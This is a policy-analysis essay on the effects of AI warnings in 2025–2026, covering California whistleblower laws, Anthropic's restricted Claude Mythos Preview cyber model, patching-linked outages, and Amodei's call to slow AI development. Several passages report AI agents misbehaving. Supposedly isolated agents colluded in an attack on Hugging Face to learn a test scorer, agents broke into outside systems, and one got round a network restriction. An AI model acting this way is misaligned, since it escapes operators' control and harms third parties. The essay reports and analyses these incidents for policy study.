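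Public concern seems to restrain legislators more on simple, visible votes than on the details of a bill. Voters can easily understand a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, and a senator's opponents can use a vote for it in an advertisement. Few voters would notice whether a whistleblower law covers contractors. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53 within a few days in early September 2025, and the legislature does not publish records of who asks for such changes.

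### Staff influence or company consent

A rival explanation is that these laws passed once companies found them acceptable. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, then signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and the bill's sponsors said much the same about internal reporting. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain the difference well. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold and reserves most duties for developers with high revenue. Trade groups made the same objection to SB 53, and he signed it anyway.

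Company consent explains when a law passed and how strict it was better than the staff warnings do, but it does not explain everything. Anthropic had also thought SB 1047 worth having on balance, and the trade groups still opposed SB 53 unless legislators changed it further. The experts' report also gave Newsom a reason to act that he had lacked in 2024.

The staff warnings better explain why these laws protect whistleblowers at all. Legislators quoted the letter, and SB 53's sponsors adopted its reasoning and parts of its first two requests. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) also links the protections to concerns raised by staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But company pressure weakened the whistleblower protections too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies feared staff would use broad protections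 unfairly, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

No public record yet shows that anyone has used the new channels. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is not due until January 2027. Companies also have no duty to publish what staff tell them internally. Staff may have had nothing to report, they may not have trusted the channels, or the channels may have worked and companies fixed the problems quietly. Some staff still warned the public directly, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026.

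### The verdict at each step

The staff warnings got attention from journalists and legislators, and the fight over equity gave reporters a story about money and secrecy as well as future risks. No survey shows whether the warnings changed what the public believed about AI. They do not seem to have made AI a higher priority for voters, since thousands of calls to the governor's office did not save SB 1047 and there was little public protest when legislators weakened SB 53.

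The staff warnings clearly influenced OpenAI's exit agreements and probably influenced the whistleblower provisions of California's bills. There is little evidence that they determined whether those bills became law, and no evidence yet of reduced harm. The whistleblower protections would matter most if an employee reported a danger in time for someone to stop it, but people outside the companies and the attorney general's office might not know that this had happened.

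## A warning given to defenders first: Claude Mythos Preview and software security in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic took a warning directly to organisations that could act on it, whereas the AI company staff who spoke out in 2024 had to hope that journalists and legislators would act. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave it to companies that build and maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had anything as good.

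A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let an attacker steal data, take over a computer or make it crash. Developers fix it with a patch, a piece of corrected code, which protects people only once they install it. Because a patch can also break something that worked, a bank may test it for weeks before installing it, which leaves the flaw open in the meantime.

### What Anthropic warned about

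The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been there for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The developers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

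Anthropic expected other AI models to gain such abilities soon, and some of the people using them might not be careful or well-meaning. It wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It thought that securing the world's software might take years, but that AI would probably improve substantially within a few months.

Anthropic asked specific organisations to act, which the extinction statement of 2023 had not done. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. They were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million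 to open-source organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 mainly so that others could study and discuss it, whereas Anthropic gave its partners a tool for removing the danger. This makes the effect of Anthropic's warning hard to isolate. A company that fixed 200 flaws that spring may have done so because the model found them, whether or not the company believed Anthropic's forecast. It is easier to judge the warning and the restricted access together, by comparing them with an ordinary release in which attackers would have got the model on the same day as everyone else. Simon Willison, a software developer, preferred the restriction, writing the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that it "sounds necessary to me".

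Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Partners would pay for the model once the free credits ran out, and a product too dangerous to release attracts attention, as OpenAI's critics had said of GPT-2.

### A head start of about three weeks

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, governments thought they needed independent verification. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access and could compare the model with earlier ones because it had been testing AI models' cyber skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April, confirmed that the model was a step up from its predecessors. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The institute's May follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI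 cyber capability advancing?*, found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better still. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outpaced the institute's earlier trends, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a new trend.

The tests supported Anthropic's claim about what the model could do. They could not show how much damage such models would cause.

They also showed how little time the warning had given defenders. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) reported that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The institute regards hacking skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any developer that builds a good enough coding model will probably have built one that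 is good at hacking too. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed to an analysis in which even a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

The real head start was somewhat longer than 23 days, because many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. "Comparable" also doesn't mean equal, and Anthropic later cited two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview did best. But a few extra weeks matter little to an organisation that needs months to test and install a patch.

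On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, according to the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic released two models of the same class. Claude Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a less capable model, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic therefore kept limits on the dangerous abilities after it stopped restricting the model itself, but it had no control over what its competitors released.

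### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired in total.

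The record is more detailed for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts on a dashboard. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures as they stood in May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
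| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Not all of these are real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, often because maintainers asked for them that way. Anthropic also misses some unannounced repairs. But a flaw counts as patched once a patch exists, even if few people have installed it.

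The figures for May cover a period before most patches were due, because the software industry usually allows 90 days for a repair. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the work of overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Businesses that used Anthropic's tools on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that finding flaws was no longer the main bottleneck.

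Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, questioned some of the numbers nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202, and that developers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thought AI tools were very useful for finding flaws.

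Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, 2026). Anthropic had a good reason to keep them secret, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell a real danger from an exaggerated one.

### Governments and thin staffing

Britain's response was mostly technical. Besides the tests, its National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials from the beginning, and later planned to work with the United States and its allies to choose more partners.

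The American agency with the most direct responsibility, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was shrinking. CISA helps protect government networks and essential services, and Mother Jones reports that it had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office in 2025. In the spring of 2026 his administration proposed cutting its programmes by a further $700 million. At a House hearing in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not directly answer a question about whether the cuts had been a mistake. Many of the losses came before Anthropic's warning, so they were not a reaction to it. But if the warning had made software security a higher priority for the administration, CISA's budget is one of the first places it should have shown.

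### October's flaws

On 21 October, organisations around the world hurried to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI systems, and those affected included banks, airlines, telephone companies, government services, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. CISA urged organisations to install the patches or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. This would disrupt some services, but a website that is down for a day does less damage than one that leaks its customers' data.

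So many flaws were announced that month, including the PHP ones, that security workers called it "Black October". The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth, quoted by NDTV, said that three times as many high- and critical-severity flaws were discovered in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. This counts only the flaws that were found, most of which had been in the software for years. Finding a flaw is the first step towards removing it, but flaws become more dangerous once attackers can find them too, or once a patch reveals them and some users are slow to install it.

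Anthropic's open-source work directly accounts for little of the rise. By November it had led to 230 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws, which receives tens of thousands a year. Anthropic's partners probably added many more, but so did people using other AI systems.

### Six days in November

Between 12 and 17 November, several large American organisations had serious outages. Their first explanations were vague, and some became clearer over the next three weeks.

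| Date | Outage | Early explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A problem during an earlier capacity upgrade | A hidden defect that made servers fail under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network; all US departures stopped for about four and a half hours | Too much data from routers in Texas and Arkansas | A router badly installed on a faulty fibre-optic line (preliminary) |
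| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | |
| 17 November | An internal communications network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance | Patches for a flaw that AI had helped to find |

Officials and the companies found no evidence of an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was also no evidence that the incidents were related. According to Mother Jones, others in the administration, including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, thought that so many strange failures must share a cause.

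Hurried patching was the most likely cause of the outages. In *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Singh relays a *Financial Times* report in which Senator Mark Warner blamed the pressure to repair AI-discovered flaws immediately, often several at once. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that multiple patches had caused the outage at the NSA. Both were making informed guesses before investigators had finished. Early public reports tied only the NSA outage to repairing an AI-discovered flaw. That link came from Clayton, who said the agency had been patching a flaw announced in October. The NSA's description, "routine maintenance", is consistent with his account because maintenance includes installing patches. The agency said its most important functions kept working.

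Later findings make the theory less likely for the two largest outages. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, identifies a defect in a version of Windows used by its email gateways as the cause. The defect caused trouble only when some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams service had moved onto the same machines, and North American demand was at its peak, all at the same time. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* adds that the change containing the defect had begun rolling out in July, and that tests missed the defect because they used older hardware and different traffic. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. Hurried patching could still have contributed if the planned maintenance included security patches, but the published explanations contain no sign that it did.

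At the FAA, a contractor's technician was replacing old equipment, not repairing a security flaw. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the technician had given up on installing the router in October. He returned on 13 November and "forced it through", unaware that the fibre-optic line was faulty. The router then flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Both accounts concern a badly managed upgrade, and neither involves AI. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that a similar failure in 2009 had led the agency to adopt safeguards, but Bedford now doubted that they had been effective.

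The FAA disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor, so the explanation may still change.

### Did the warning help, come too late or do harm?

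Supporters of Anthropic's decision can point to Mozilla's 271 repairs and the 629 open-source patches. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the patches. The danger was also real, since Google reported stopping a planned mass attack in which criminals had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw. However, Google and the software's maker dealt with that flaw themselves. The absence of a known catastrophe is weaker evidence for the decision, because criminals may have been slow to adopt the new models, and skilled attackers try not to be noticed.

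The case that the warning came too late rests on how long repairs take. Even if every partner had started on 7 April, 23 days was far too little time to repair decades of old code. Seven months later, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. CISA had fewer staff to help, and Perlroth said that firms that respond to break-ins had a six-month backlog. An earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had used the time to hire people and replace old systems. The FAA had known for years that its equipment was out of date and still had not finished replacing it.

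The response itself may also have done harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations may have. The NSA outage is the only November case with public evidence for this. The PHP flaws forced some organisations to choose between disruption and exposure. But Anthropic's warning did not necessarily cause the harm from hurried patching. Researchers with other AI models would have found many of the same flaws, and administrators would have had to hurry anyway. Anthropic may even have reduced the rush by getting some repairs done in the spring. The three readings can all be partly true, since a patch can protect one organisation, reach another too late and crash the systems of a third.

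Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple were all launch partners, and all three had outages. This may not mean that the companies repairing the most flaws also broke the most systems, because Anthropic chose partners whose software huge numbers of people depend on, and their failures make the news more often than those of smaller companies. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase said their outages had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and Apple said its outage was not the result of an attack.

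Better data could settle much of this. For each outage, investigators could publish what change staff were making, whether it was a security patch, how long they had tested it and whether a deadline had cut the testing short. Counts of similar outages in earlier years would show whether six days like these were unusual, or whether journalists had started reporting failures they would normally ignore. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many users had installed the patches and whether attackers broke into early partners less often than into similar organisations without access.

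Anthropic's ledger could help show whether the project closed holes before attackers found them. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Researchers could then compare the ledger with lists of flaws that attackers have used. If attackers tried to exploit a flaw in October that developers had patched in June, that would be good evidence that the project had prevented harm. If Anthropic had found the flaw in June but attackers used it before a patch existed, the repair would have come too late.

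### From attention to reduced harm

The warning got the attention of its intended audience, including software companies, security experts and governments. It may also have changed some of their beliefs, since the AI Security Institute's tests gave them a good reason to accept Anthropic's claim about the model. Even critics such as Schneier and Garrity questioned Anthropic's data rather than AI's ability to find flaws. No survey shows what the wider public thought of the warning.

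Software security became a higher priority inside the partner companies but, judging by CISA's budget, not in the White House. The outages had the potential to be a focusing event, but the agency with a proposal ready was the Department of Transportation, which used the ground stop to argue for money to modernise air traffic control, part of an overhaul that FedScoop puts at $50 billion. The overhaul might make flying more reliable, but it would do little about AI-discovered flaws in other software.

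The warning clearly affected decisions. Anthropic held back its own product, more than 50 organisations used it to search their software, and developers repaired at least several hundred flaws they had not known about. They did so within weeks, without a new law or a disaster forcing them to. The repairs have probably prevented some break-ins, but nobody has measured how many or weighed that benefit against outages like the NSA's.

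## The call to slow down in 2026

Project Glasswing gave software companies time to repair old flaws, but it did not slow the development of new models. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the idea the same day, whereas no leading developer had agreed to the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

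So much else happened in those months that it would be easy to credit Amodei's call with things that began before it or would have happened anyway. Before the call, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and Congress had a bill to consider. By the end of November, the main developers had signed an accord with the president, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress.

### Before September

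Regulation was under discussion by June. Amodei had just published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that governments should be able to intervene when an AI system presents serious risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The US government had shown that it could intervene without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks and ended after informal negotiations. Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most capable models. They introduced it in July.

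That month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Over the summer, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request for government backing of international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so.

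On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

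In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he risked money by leaving, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in 2024. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* quotes a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei's essay appeared days after Coxon's resignation.

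### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

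His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet. That period runs from March to September 2027.

He proposed three steps. Leading developers would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's, as some banks do for government supervisors. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which it could do without anyone else's consent.

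Amodei did not define pacing as halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought that the models were worth studying and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

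The central phrase of Amodei's essay matches the title of the staff letter, and he linked to the letter's website when he used the phrase, so the staff probably influenced how he presented the idea. This doesn't show they changed his mind, but his own list of reasons is good evidence that the July attack did.

Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

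Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who complained in response of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

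### What the companies stopped, and what they kept doing

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic announced or reportedly made several pauses and delays.

| Date | Company | What it paused or delayed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its response to the Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Improving alignment and security |
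| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent in training had got round a network restriction |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to January | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |

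Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers intend. Axios reported what OpenAI did in August, the Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the company's steps on GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press gave a somewhat different reason for the September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

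Amodei's essay cannot have caused the August pauses, which came before it. OpenAI's September decisions came after the essay, but the company had specific failures to explain them, and it might have acted on those failures whatever Amodei had written. (His essay and Altman's reply may have made it less embarrassing to stop.)

Anthropic's delayed training run is different, because Amodei said no security incident caused it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks. Dozens of technical staff had moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow. This is the clearest case of a developer slowing down because it thought developers should, but Anthropic's own chief executive had made the call to slow down.

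HotAir reprinted a post by a sceptic who thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and then described the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether this is true. An evaluator inside the company could tell the public, if the company let them publish what they saw. Anthropic said in November that it had started working with such evaluators.

Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI defended these releases by saying they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. That is consistent with the essay. A reader of the news would have seen no slowdown that autumn, because the models released in November had finished training before the delay began. Six weeks is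 about a ninth of one year, the shorter of the periods Amodei hoped to gain.

### An accord without a law

Republican leaders in Washington mostly answered that the companies were responsible for safety. Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, describes two television interviews on 13 September in which Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. Johnson also wanted the companies' heads to meet the president.

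On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. The accord left room for later regulation, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called this "self-policing". Amodei welcomed the accord and later gave the reason not to rely on it: a single company that broke its promises could endanger the public.

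The accord is the government action that Amodei's call most plausibly influenced. It came 17 days after his essay, and Johnson had suggested the meeting the day after the essay appeared. The accord's outside auditors also resemble the evaluators in Amodei's first step. But the July attack was an equally good reason for an accord, and the terms suited Trump, who did not want a law. If the call did lead to the accord, it may also have made legislation look less urgent by giving Trump another way to respond.

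A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, announced in late September, matches Amodei's third step. But it came out of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, and governments plan state visits too far ahead for a few days of news to prompt one.

Congress passed none of the AI bills before it. Besides the FRONTIER Act, these included the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules exist. Three bipartisan bills, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, concern the technology that reaches China.

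On 4 December 2026, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas might become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, carried by CityNews). The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state laws, and had not decided whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI.

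Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright and censorship. A compromise bill based on that framework might leave out the dangers Amodei had described.

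### Did AI move votes?

On 3 November Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the view that voters had signalled that they were "unhappy about AI", but surveys of voters support a much weaker claim.

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. Voters in the CBS News exit poll also put the economy first and democracy second, and about six in ten said Trump was a factor in their choice.

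AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the 2026 elections, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Candidates including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

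Most opponents of data centres voted for Democratic candidates, and CBS News concluded from this that the opposition benefited Democrats. That doesn't follow from the figures alone. Suppose 54% of all voters choose a Democrat. If data centres influenced nobody, about 54% of opponents would still vote Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed data centres, and they mostly voted Republican anyway. An issue changes the vote only if it leads somebody to choose a different candidate or to turn out when they would have stayed at home, and no published exit poll measures that for AI.

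Concern about AI had grown most among adults under 30, but inflation and opposition to Trump are enough to explain why voters of that age swung toward Democrats. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters under 30 supported a Democrat for the House, whereas two years earlier they had split roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris. About six in ten young voters said they were voting partly to oppose Trump, and most voters of all ages said inflation had caused their families at least moderate hardship. Voters under 30 were also only about a tenth of the electorate.

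Even if opposition to data centres did win Democrats some seats, that would be little evidence about the effect of developers' warnings, because people were objecting to a building near their homes. House leaders seem to have understood the difference, because in the week after Amodei's essay they scheduled a vote on who pays for data centres' electricity.

Groups on both sides spent money on the campaign. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Donors announced these sums early, so they aren't totals of what the groups had spent by November, but on these figures the supporters of light regulation started with about five times as much.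 The spending shows that both sides expected the next Congress to matter. It is a poor guide to what voters cared about, since a donor can spend millions on a subject that most people ignore.

Spending continued after the vote. In the first days of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

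### Warnings, incidents and the policy window

People who think the warnings opened a policy window can point to all three of Kingdon's streams. After the summer, few politicians denied there was a problem. Several proposals were ready, and the majority in Congress was about to change. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the window felt "wide open" after "rogue AI incidents" and employees' warnings. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, citing public engagement and the states' new laws.

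Others credit the incidents. Amodei partly supports this view, since he named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that changed his mind. OpenAI paused training because of what its agents had done. An August dial test by Engagious had also suggested that an account of the attack moved listeners whom company leaders' warnings had not.

Yet the attack was an unusual focusing event. Birkland's examples were earthquakes and oil spills, which need no explanation, but this attack left no physical damage and most participants in the dial test had not heard of it. It mattered because of what it seemed to reveal about future systems, which Kasperson and colleagues would have called its signal value. People learned about this from METR, the companies and essays such as Amodei's. The incident made the warnings more believable, and the warnings explained why a break-in that hurt nobody was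 worth worrying about, so dividing the credit between them makes little sense.

Neither explains how the legislation began. Obernolte and Trahan were circulating their draft in June, before the break-ins became public. The summer's events may have changed the chance of such a bill passing, but that will become clear only when Congress votes.

### Why not slow down alone?

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, answered Amodei on the evening of 12 September. He wrote that the frontier companies were free to slow down and should, in the *Washington Post*'s words, "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He had a point, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each just paused some of their work without asking anyone.

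Amodei would reply that one company can't slow the frontier alone. If Anthropic waits and its competitors don't, one of them will soon have the most capable model, and Anthropic will have lost customers and influence for nothing. An agreement among competitors would avoid that, but firms that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is why he wanted the government involved. According to Saunders, Congress already had a bill that would deal with the antitrust problem but had not scheduled it for a vote.

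Anthropic's own plans show roughly how much a company is willing to do alone. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. The gap may show that competition prevents companies from doing what they think is right, though a critic could say that Anthropic could wait 60 days if safety requires it. Which interpretation is right depends on how much ground the company would lose in the extra 46 days, and Anthropic has not published an estimate.

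### Rules for everyone, or rules for rivals?

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In October 2025 he called its lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body to test models before release. He thought models would queue for approval and that China would win as a result.

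Critics on the left suspected Amodei's motives for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Karpf agreed that the industry needed regulation but did not want Amodei to design it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, took a similar view.

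These charges can be tested against two documents, which differ a good deal. On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
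| When the government may block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a set level without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, through an administrative process |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Come from the government or hold its licence, and work inside the company |
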